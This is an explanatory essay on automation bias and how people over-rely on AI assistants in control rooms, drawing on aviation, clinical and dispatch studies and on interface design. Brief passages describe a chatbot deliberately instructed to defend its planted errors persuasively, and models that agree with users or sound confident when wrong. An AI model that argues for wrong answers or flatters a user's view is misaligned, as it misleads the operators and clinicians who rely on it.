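*LeRAAT* (2025), an aviation prototype, connects a language model to a flight simulator and gives the pilot recommendations based on flight data, weather and the aircraft's manuals, such as a suitable airport to divert to after a failure. Its first evaluation with professional pilots explored whether the recommendations were relevant and left the pilot in charge. It makes sense to establish relevance first, but a relevant recommendation can still come at a bad time.

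Wen and colleagues tried to solve the timing problem by measuring the pilot's workload continuously. Eight licensed pilots worked through part of a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality, wearing sensors that recorded blood flow in the front of the brain. A small language model used these readings to choose how to present the next step. It showed only the essential action when the pilot seemed overloaded, and added sound, text and detail when the pilot seemed underloaded. Each pilot also did the task with randomly chosen guidance and, separately, with just the paper checklist and an alert for errors.

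According to the brain readings, the adaptive guidance worked as intended. Pilots' working memory was in the range classed as optimal more often with adaptive guidance than with random guidance or the paper checklist. Their perception was also in that range more often with adaptive guidance than with the checklist, but random guidance did even better. Their attention did not change.

But the pilots made about a third fewer errors with the plain checklist than with the adaptive guidance. Wen and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have made them complacent, while the checklist forced them to concentrate. They also claim shorter completion times in the abstract, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eight pilots are too few for firm conclusions, and the task was a routine check on the ground. Still, a company that measured only workload would have judged this assistant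 successful, so a trial in a control room must also count errors.

### Drafts of one's own records

An assistant can also draft a record of work someone has just done, as AI scribes do for doctors. Most of the scribes Ontario's auditor general tested left out key details, so the doctor has to check each draft. The draft saves time only if reading and correcting it is quicker than writing the note.

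This check is easiest for people who record their own work. A doctor who reads a draft just after the consultation can compare it with a fresh memory of what the patient said. An operator who has just switched the feed pumps can check a drafted log entry in a few seconds and will probably notice if it names the wrong pump. The check gets worse as the delay grows, so it makes sense to approve each entry right away rather than twenty at the end of a shift.

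The summary for the morning crew is harder to check because the morning operator was not there during the night and has no memory to compare it with. Alarms also leave less time for checking. A log entry can usually wait a few minutes, but during an alarm, conditions in the column can keep changing while the operator checks.

### A quiet shift and an alarm flood

Average times are a reasonable guide on a quiet shift, when an occasional extra ten minutes does no harm. In an upset, the operator has a deadline, so it matters how often they finish the work before the trip acts or something breaks.

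In the earlier example, the search by hand always takes 12 minutes. With the assistant, it takes four minutes nine times out of ten, and 18 minutes the tenth time, when the assistant's answer is wrong.

| Time available | Search by hand | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Never in time | In time 9 times out of 10 |
| 15 minutes | Always in time | In time 9 times out of 10 |
| 20 minutes | Always in time | Always in time |

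With 15 minutes available, the assistant is the worse choice, even though it is more than twice as fast on average. With ten minutes, it is the only method that can work, because searching without it takes 12 minutes. This is the best argument for the Turin participants who turned to the AI when they ran out of time. However, the company should prevent this situation by giving operators a better index or a printed card beside the screen before any upset occurs.

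An alarm flood also leaves less time for each alarm and makes each question take longer. If ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, the operator has one minute for each. Asking about one alarm and checking the answer takes four minutes, so the operator can do this for two alarms and has two minutes left for the other eight. Checking also takes longer because the operator keeps stopping to silence alarms and then has to find their place again. The assistant may also be wrong more often, since questions about several simultaneous faults are unusual. If checking takes six minutes and the error rate is 30 percent, the average time per question rises from 5.4 to 11.2 minutes.

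Instructions from a colleague or supervisor do not always help either. In the Turin alarm flood, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them managed to. An assistant that writes "focus on the reactor temperature" during an alarm flood is unlikely to do better, and its message adds to what the operator has to read.

On a quiet night, by contrast, the operator has plenty of time to check the assistant's answers but needs little help, and may need the work itself to stay alert. A company could use this time to prepare for the busy hours. If technicians have taken the column's overfill trip out of service, the operator can ask the assistant at the start of the shift for the procedure for a high level, compare it with the approved document and keep it open on a side screen. If the level rises at four in the morning, the operator can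 use the checked procedure without asking the assistant anything.

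## Why operators stop checking

On a quiet night an operator has time to check everything the assistant writes, and probably does so for the first few weeks. After some months of correct answers, the same operator may open the cited page only when an answer looks odd. Nobody decided on this change, and the written rule still requires operators to check every answer.

Operators who stop looking for evidence against an assistant's output are showing a form of automation bias. Much of this bias comes from habits that serve people well in the rest of their work, rather than from laziness, so reminders to be careful do little to prevent it.

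### What a check is worth

The more accurate the assistant is, the more time a missed error has to waste before checking saves time overall. If a check takes three minutes and finds every error, the threshold is three minutes divided by the error rate, which is five hours if one answer in 100 is wrong and 50 hours if one in 1,000 is. Dealing with a ruined pump seal or a leak of flammable liquid may well take longer than that, so checking can still be worthwhile. But the operator spends three minutes on every check and almost never sees a benefit. With one error in 100, someone who checks every answer spends five hours on checks for each mistake found.

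Operators also have to guess the error rate from the answers they have seen. If the assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time, about 36 percent of operators (0.98⁵⁰) will see no errors in their first 50 answers, and they may reasonably conclude that it is reliable on the things they ask about. Once they stop checking, they no longer learn about the error rate, because an unchecked error looks the same as a correct answer until something goes wrong. The assistant therefore appears to improve even if it has not changed.

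Operators spend the time saved on other work, such as answering the phone, signing permits or responding to an alarm on another unit. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. In a control room, other tasks nearly always do. An operator may therefore skip a check without trusting the assistant much, simply because other work produces a visible result.

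This can cancel the benefit of a better model. If an assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time and operators catch 90 percent of its errors, 1 percent of its answers are wrong and uncaught. Suppose a new version is wrong only 2 percent of the time, and the operators, who have noticed the improvement, now catch half of the errors. The result is again 1 percent. (These figures are illustrative, and the real loss of vigilance might be smaller or larger.)

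Checking less is sometimes reasonable, since nobody needs to verify every sentence of the weekly production note. But the log summary and the pump procedure come from the same assistant, on the same screen and in the same style, so a habit that is harmless for the note can easily spread to them.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial processes. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the automation and stepping in when it fails. This replaces work that people do reasonably well with monitoring, which they do badly. Research on vigilance had already shown that after about half an hour, even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens.

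She also pointed out that a company installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether the automation is working properly. If the machine uses more data than a person can, or works faster, the operator cannot repeat its work in the time available and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Judging an output by whether it looks right is a particularly weak defence against a language model's mistakes. A failing controller may produce a set value far outside the normal range, which looks wrong to anyone who knows the column. A language model has learned to continue text in a likely way, so its mistakes tend to look acceptable, such as a start-up procedure that is missing one of its ten steps.

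Bainbridge's argument doesn't fully apply to assistants. An operator who asks the assistant a question is active and wants the answer, unlike one who watches a screen for half an hour. The argument applies best to output that arrives without a question, shift after shift. The morning operator who reads the assistant's summaries is in effect watching for one missing line in several months of good summaries.

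### Missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The morning operator makes this error by trusting the level transmitter because the log summary left out the warning. A commission error is following wrong advice from the machine, as when the operator starts the new feed pump using the old pump's procedure.

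Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced each event and what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail, and said the gauges and the map were always right.

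Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong instructions followed | 65% | No instructions to follow |
| Correct responses across all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The first row is the best evidence that the aid caused the omissions, because both groups faced the same six events. Pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing an event, so the students with the aid did not react at all to 41 percent of these events. The second row has no comparison group, because students without the aid had no instructions to disobey. Still, nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one.

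A manager who looked only at the last row would have approved the aid, because average performance improved. The aid helped on the 88 events where it was right. On the other 12, subtracting the published averages shows that the students with the aid responded correctly to fewer than six, while those without it responded correctly to almost all.

The students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. So a company cannot assume that operators who say they distrust the assistant will check it. The students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

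Some omission errors follow from sound reasoning. Suppose one night in ten produces a log entry that matters to the morning shift, and the assistant's summary includes nine out of ten of these entries. When the summary contains no such entry, the chance that the log does is 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1 percent. An operator who reads the full log on mornings like this will find something important roughly once in 90 times. Skipping the log on any given morning is therefore defensible, but a few skipped logs a year will contain a warning that nobody on the new shift has seen.

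### Training, experience and a second pair of eyes

A company that learns about automation bias will probably want to train its operators to avoid it. Skitka's group tried several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others that they *must*. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each instruction.

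Only the explanation of the two errors made a clear difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the ordinary training. That is about a third fewer, but still more than two in five. It had no effect on omission errors. The order to verify, the word on the screen and the second person did not significantly reduce either kind. (The second person also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through, which is not unlike a colleague in a control room who has a job of their own.)

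Omissions are harder to train away, plausibly because a wrong instruction gives the operator something to compare with the gauge, while an omission gives no signal that it is time to check.

Professional pilots did no better in at least one test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the aircraft's alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Although the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards, the pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. Because they knew the rule, a written exam would not have revealed the problem.

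Across many experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. Skitka's result suggests that the right training can reduce commission errors somewhat, but a risk assessment should not assume that training solves the problem.

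Experience helps operators recognise a bad explanation of equipment they know well, but only if they stop to think about the answer, which even experienced operators may not do.

### What language models add

The students' monitoring aid could only announce an event and name a button. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) reviews how language models differ from such aids, and four of the differences matter in a control room.

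Fluent writing hides errors because people treat polish as a sign of quality. This works fairly well with human writers, since a colleague who doesn't know a pump usually writes a vague or halting answer about it, but a language model writes an invented pressure limit as smoothly as a real one.

The assistant's confident tone has a similar effect. Readers take a statement without a "probably" as a sign of certainty. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones whether or not they are correct, so training may reinforce this tone.

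Operators find it hard to learn where the assistant is weak because it answers questions on so many subjects, including pumps, permits, relays and holiday rules. A conventional alarm program does only one thing, so an operator soon finds out which faults it misses. Twenty good answers about the column are little evidence that the next answer, about an electrical relay, will be right, but people generalise poorly from one subject to another when they judge these models.

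Agreement with the user may be the most damaging of the four during a diagnosis. If the operator suspects the transmitter and the assistant agrees, there seem to be two opinions in favour of a faulty sensor. But if the assistant agreed because of how the operator put the question, its answer isn't an independent opinion. People usually check when they are contradicted, and a model that tends to agree removes that reason to check.

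There is only weak evidence that an assistant's explanations help operators find its mistakes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that readers tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0 percent of cases without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference well within chance. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points. But they had much the same effect on people's willingness to follow advice whether it was right or wrong, so there is no sign that they helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

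### Physicians with faulty advice

The clearest evidence about language models and trained professionals comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

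Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group with faulty advice 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with error-free advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those with faulty advice. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70 percent in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

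These averages cover all six cases, although the second group received bad advice on only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the cases with bad advice. The model's age matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

The trial compares bad advice with good advice. Every participant had access to ChatGPT, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better without it. Half of the cases in the second group contained an error, a far higher rate than an assistant would have in service. That could have made the physicians more suspicious than usual, in which case the trial understates the danger of a rare error. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because each group had 22 people and the results are so far available only as a preprint, but it is hard to argue that 20 hours of training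 protected the physicians.

### What over-reliance looks like on the screen

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people do while they accept wrong answers. In the study, 77 participants from two universities used a chatbot seeded with plausible errors to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. Software recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and the researchers looked for patterns associated with keeping more or fewer of the errors.

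In the trip-planning task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the ranking task, participants who relied far too much on the chatbot went back to it for each item, while more independent participants read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.

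In the article and trip tasks, some participants began by reading the assignment before they turned to the chatbot. This pattern, the most relevant one to a control room, never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance. Several of the participants who read first said they already had an outline in mind. They worked like the supervisor who lists the valves from the drawing before opening the assistant's draft.

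A smaller group seemed to hesitate and questioned the chatbot, but then accepted its wrong answer. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors with convincing reasons, and an ordinary model may abandon a wrong answer more easily. The follow-up question probably felt like an independent check, but it went to the same chatbot that had given the wrong answer.

These are all correlations. People who read the assignment first may simply be more careful, so making everyone read first might not produce the same result. The participants were also mostly young people whose mistakes could not damage a plant. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that evidence of harm from over-reliance in everyday use is still thin and largely limited to isolated cases. They attribute this partly to a lack of good ways to measure it.

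### Two measures of reliance

How often operators agree with the assistant reveals very little about whether they check its answers, though it is the simplest measure. An operator who agrees 90 percent of the time may have reached the same conclusion independently each time, or may not have thought at all.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that separate these cases. Both require the person to answer first, then see the advice, and then give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, calls them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

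- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice when their own first answer was wrong.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

Suppose two operators each diagnose the same 100 simulated faults, give the same first answers, and get the same advice from the assistant.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Operator A right in the end | Operator B right in the end |
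|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 85 | 85 |

Each operator would have been right 75 times alone and was right 85 times with the assistant, so their accuracy is equal. But A's relative AI reliance is 16/20, or 80 percent, and A's relative self-reliance is only 4/10, or 40 percent. For B the figures are 60 and 80 percent. A abandoned six correct diagnoses after seeing the assistant's advice, and B abandoned two. B left eight mistakes uncorrected, compared with A's four, but B would have made those mistakes without an assistant. If following bad advice tends to do more harm than missing good advice, the plant is safer with B.

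A change that improves one measure of reliance can worsen another. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people given explanations with examples took more of the correct advice than people given explanations based on features of the case, but abandoned more of their own correct answers than people given no explanation. A supplier could make explanations with examples look successful by reporting only the first result.

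Neither measure covers the last group in the table, where the operator and the assistant are both wrong. In a control room, this may be the most dangerous group, because discussion ends once the two agree. Both measures also require the operator to give an answer before seeing the advice, which the morning operator who reads a log summary never does. Asking for that answer may make operators think harder than they normally would, so simulator results may overstate how well they perform at work.

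Ibrahim and colleagues add that a conversation has no single moment of decision. An operator may accept the assistant's diagnosis that the condenser is fouled, reject its proposed remedy, and use its list of readings to watch. The researchers suggest recording how much of a draft the user changes and whether the user opens the sources, and planting known errors in controlled studies. If users rarely open the sources, that is a warning sign even when the answers are correct.

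### When operators ignore good advice

Operators can also cause harm by ignoring correct advice. The best example comes from Copenhagen's emergency line, where dispatchers have to recognise cardiac arrests over the phone. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that analysed the audio of calls and flagged suspected cardiac arrests. The model was an earlier kind of AI that classified calls and did not generate text. The software alerted dispatchers in a random half of the flagged cases and withheld the alert in the rest.

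Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1 percent) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) without it, a difference that chance could explain. They were no faster with it either, although the alert appeared on average about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest themselves. In 22 cases the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest despite a correct alert on the screen.

The dispatchers had some reason for their caution, because about 82 percent of the alerts were false. A dispatcher who followed one was supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once. The researchers estimated that obeying every alert during the 16 months would have found 54 more cardiac arrests and led to 1,519 additional full responses, or about 28 for each arrest found. This would have raised emergency ambulance dispatches by only 2.7 percent. A service might well accept the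 extra responses for the chance to save some of those patients. But that is a decision for the service, and a dispatcher who has just seen four false alerts in a row is badly placed to make it during a call.

The alerts may also have had a small benefit that the trial could not detect. Its planners wanted enough calls to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 percent, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points.

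Physicians sometimes fail to benefit from a language model too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to a model and the others only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions or asked less useful questions than the researchers did.

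The dispatchers and the flight students may both have judged the next output by how reliable earlier ones had been. People tend to stop checking outputs that are mostly right and stop acting on alerts that are mostly false. A chemical plant could have both problems at once. Operators may accept the assistant's procedures without checking them, but dismiss its warnings about instruments because last month it flagged three transmitters that were working properly.

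This limits what a company can achieve by telling operators to be more sceptical. General distrust may stop them from abandoning a correct diagnosis because of bad advice, but it also makes them reject good advice when their own diagnosis is wrong. They need a way to tell good advice from bad in the time available, and that depends mostly on what the screen shows them (the subject of the next section).

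### What "a human makes the final decision" guarantees

Companies often defend an assistant by saying that a human makes the final decision. If that is true, it has real value, because a wrong answer cannot start a pump by itself. The operator can stop, check another instrument or phone the technician in the field, and may know something that is in none of the documents. It is also clear who gave the order.

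Giving people the opportunity to check a system's output does not guarantee that they will check it. The students in the flight simulation pressed every button themselves and followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. The physicians in Pakistan were free to ignore ChatGPT, and the dispatchers in Copenhagen were free to ignore the alerts. In all three cases a human made the final decision, but the quality of those decisions varied a great deal.

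In the earlier estimate for the chemical plant, if operators caught 90 percent of the assistant's harmful errors, one error a year reached the plant with nothing to stop it. If they caught only 35 percent, the share of wrong instructions that the students refused, 6.5 errors a year would reach it. Trained operators working on their own plant should do better than students using a joystick, but few companies are likely to know by how much.

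The phrase can also make the operator responsible for a check that the job leaves no time for. If a permit takes ten minutes to verify, a supervisor with 12 to sign before the day shift starts needs two hours. A company that allows only half an hour ensures that at least nine of them go unverified, whoever signs them.

A company that wants to count the operator's decision as a barrier has to allow time for an independent check. It also needs evidence of how often operators catch a mistake, for example from simulator sessions with planted errors. Without that evidence, it is safer to assume that the operator will follow the assistant's recommendation, and that only the interlock or the trip will stop a wrong answer.

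## Interface designs that keep the decision with the operator

A company can choose a screen design that makes errors easier to catch, whereas telling operators to stay vigilant achieves little. The main choices are when the advice appears, whether it is an answer or an objection, how much work it takes to check, and how easily the operator can act on it. Most of these choices slow people down or annoy them, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

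### Advice before or after the operator's own judgement

One of the most detailed studies of timing comes from aviation and predates language models. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for changing a route in flight when the weather turned bad. Ten pilots used each of three versions:

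- In the first, the pilot drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, altitudes and arrival time.
- In the second, the pilot could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain.
- In the third, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, and the pilot could still use the other tools.

On one simulated flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the forecast as certain and suggested a poor route, between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. Of the ten pilots who were shown this route automatically, four accepted it. Three of the ten who could ask for a route also chose it, as did one of the ten who had to draw their own.

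These groups are so small that chance would produce a gap as large as one against four about three times in ten, even if the versions were equally good. The pilots' behaviour is more informative, because they thought aloud as they worked.

On this flight, more pilots explored clearly different routes in detail in the group that received the suggestion than in the other two groups. Several worked out a better route to the west but rejected it because of some turbulence near its end, then returned to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Smith and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The suggestion seems to have become the default, so a single fault was enough to rule out an alternative.

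In an easier case, drawing the route by hand made pilots more careful. Choosing each turning point made them look closely at the map, and some noticed how near the storm they would pass if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten chose a route farther from the storm. Most pilots who saw a finished route on a national map thought it looked fine.

Working without suggestions also had drawbacks. In another case, four of the ten pilots who drew their routes chose one that took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot went around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than necessary.

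Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers who did the same experiment. They concluded that an early suggestion can change how people assess the situation, as well as how they compare solutions.

In a control room, the software could ask the operator for the likely cause of an alarm before showing the assistant's explanation. The software should keep the operator's answer out of the assistant's prompt, so that the assistant cannot simply agree with it.

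Having the assistant wait until the operator asks is not enough protection, as the three pilots in the second group show. Smith and colleagues suggest showing the best option of each kind, for example one route north of the storm and one south, so the operator has to consult the data to choose. An assistant could likewise present two possible causes of an alarm. Smith and colleagues warn that people may then fix on the options shown and overlook a better one.

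### Critique instead of recommendation

An assistant can also wait until the operator has made a plan and object only if something looks wrong, so that the operator's plan is the default. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports an early test of this idea, in which medical technologists who used a critiquing program misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than those without one. This comparison shows that critique can be better than no help, but not that it is better than a recommendation.

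The largest recent test took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult, which half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics received at random. A language model, GPT-4o, reviews the patient's record whenever the clinician finishes an important part of it, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The result appears as a traffic light:

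- Green is a tick, and the clinician carries on.
- Yellow is a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge, but may then overrule.

Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 percent of visits to 29 percent, and treatment errors from roughly 55 percent to 48 percent.

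Getting clinicians to use the tool took considerable work. An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits. In the first month with the traffic light, clinicians who saw red warnings left almost as many unresolved as colleagues whose warnings the software recorded but did not show. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to coach the others and told clinicians how their share of unresolved warnings compared with everyone else's. The share of unresolved warnings fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew.

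Ranking clinicians by how often they comply with the model's warnings is risky, because those who want a good score have a reason to comply even when the model is wrong. Penda had reviewed the red warnings and found them generally sound. A chemical plant would need to review its own warnings too, and should probably judge operators on how well they handle each warning rather than on how often they comply.

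Several details of Penda's design are worth copying. The first trials ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, which was too late because the clinician had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back. On a work permit, the check would need to run before the supervisor signs. Penda also loosened the criteria so that fewer cases were marked red, since clinicians may start to ignore frequent warnings. It added the green tick because clinicians kept waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

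Clinicians could read the green tick as approval, even though the same tick appears when the model misses an error as when the plan is correct. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but they might not reveal an error that a clinician failed to reconsider because of a tick. A neutral message such as "review finished, no objection" would sound a little less like approval.

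OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped analyze and report the results, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Its staff were also among the co-authors. The raters did not know which group each visit belonged to, which limits bias, but independent confirmation would still be valuable. Because they judged written records, some of the improvement may reflect more complete notes. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8 percent of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

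An assistant that critiques plans may also help less in a control room, because criticism is most useful where mistakes are common. For illustration, such an assistant might object to 90 percent of faulty plans and 10 percent of sound ones.

| Share of plans with a fault | Justified objections per 1,000 plans | False objections per 1,000 plans | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
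| 1 in 2 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1 in 50 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The first row is close to the rate of treatment errors at Penda. The last row may be more typical of permits from experienced supervisors. Its share of justified objections is about as low as the share of correct alerts in the Copenhagen emergency line trial, where alerts made no clear difference. To raise that share, the company has to either make the assistant object less often, which means missing more faults, or limit it to objections that software can confirm. For example, software could confirm that a permit omits a valve shown on the piping drawing, if the drawing exists as data.

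### Making people think first

Some interfaces force users to stop and think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 participants, who had to replace a meal ingredient with one lower in carbohydrates. In the first design, people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. In the second, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, it appeared only if they asked for it.

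People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, but they still sometimes followed them. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a supplier that develops its interface by asking users which version they like could remove the most effective protection.

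Yang and Ma object that such methods assume people recognise when a problem is beyond their ability. The objection seems right for advice on request, since an operator who is wrongly sure about an electrical fault may see no reason to ask for a second opinion. It is less convincing against a rule that requires a first answer every time, because that rule applies however confident the operator feels.

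A forced pause also takes time. If operators use the assistant 10,000 times a year and each use includes a 30-second pause, the pauses take 83 hours a year. Limiting them to the 500 uses that lead to an irreversible step reduces this to about four hours. It may also keep the pause effective, because people who see the same question thirty times a shift will probably learn to type anything that dismisses it. Experiments that last an hour are too short to measure how soon that happens.

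### Explanations that are cheap to check

Earlier studies of explanations seem to contradict each other. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 participants solve mazes with a simulated AI and found that explanations could help people reject wrong answers.

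The difference is probably due to how much work the explanation saves. Solving a large maze takes a while, but if the explanation marks the route, anyone can see whether it runs through a wall. Judging an argument about a law school question takes about as much thought as answering the question, so the argument saves the reader little work. In the maze experiments, explanations helped when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check. This follows from the time balance in an earlier section, where the time needed to check an answer mattered more than the model's accuracy.

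If the assistant attributes a problem to a drifting level transmitter and explains that transmitters of this type often read low after cold weather, the operator cannot easily confirm the explanation, however reasonable it sounds. It is much more useful for the assistant to report that the transmitter shows 48 percent and the gauge glass shows 80, because someone can look at the glass.

Citations help only if people open them, and evidence from ordinary web searches suggests they rarely do. Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a link inside the AI summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Operators starting a pump have far more reason to check a source than someone doing an ordinary web search.

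A company can show the cited passage, copied directly from the document, next to the answer so that operators don't have to click to see it. The passage takes up screen space, so the answer has to be shorter, which is probably an advantage.

Even an accurately quoted passage can mislead if the assistant leaves out the evidence against its answer. The plant's engineers can reduce this risk for alarms by listing in advance the readings relevant to each one. The panel then always shows those readings, whether or not they support the assistant's explanation. Someone has to prepare and update these lists, which may take a few days for a unit with 22 alarms. A large site with thousands would have to start with the alarms that need a quick response.

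### Stated uncertainty and refusal

People seem to rely somewhat less on an assistant's answers when the answers express doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The experiment only tested how people respond to doubt, and the doubt a real model expresses may not match where its answers are likely to be wrong.

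A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that a model's wording can hide its internal confidence even when that confidence is a useful signal. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations increased their trust without making the answers more accurate, while wording that matched the model's internal confidence helped them judge accuracy better. An assistant that pads a doubtful diagnosis to four paragraphs may therefore make it more convincing.

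The assistant also needs a rule for when to give no answer at all. Kalai and colleagues, who blame the usual grading of models for encouraging guesses, propose telling the model how much a mistake costs. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then a model that is right with probability p expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent sure.

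A plant can work out its own threshold in the same way. In the earlier example, a correct answer about a procedure saved eight minutes compared with searching by hand. If a wrong answer that nobody catches costs c minutes, the assistant should answer only when

p > c / (c + 8)

| Cost of an uncaught wrong answer | Confidence needed before answering |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 50% |
| 72 minutes | 90% |
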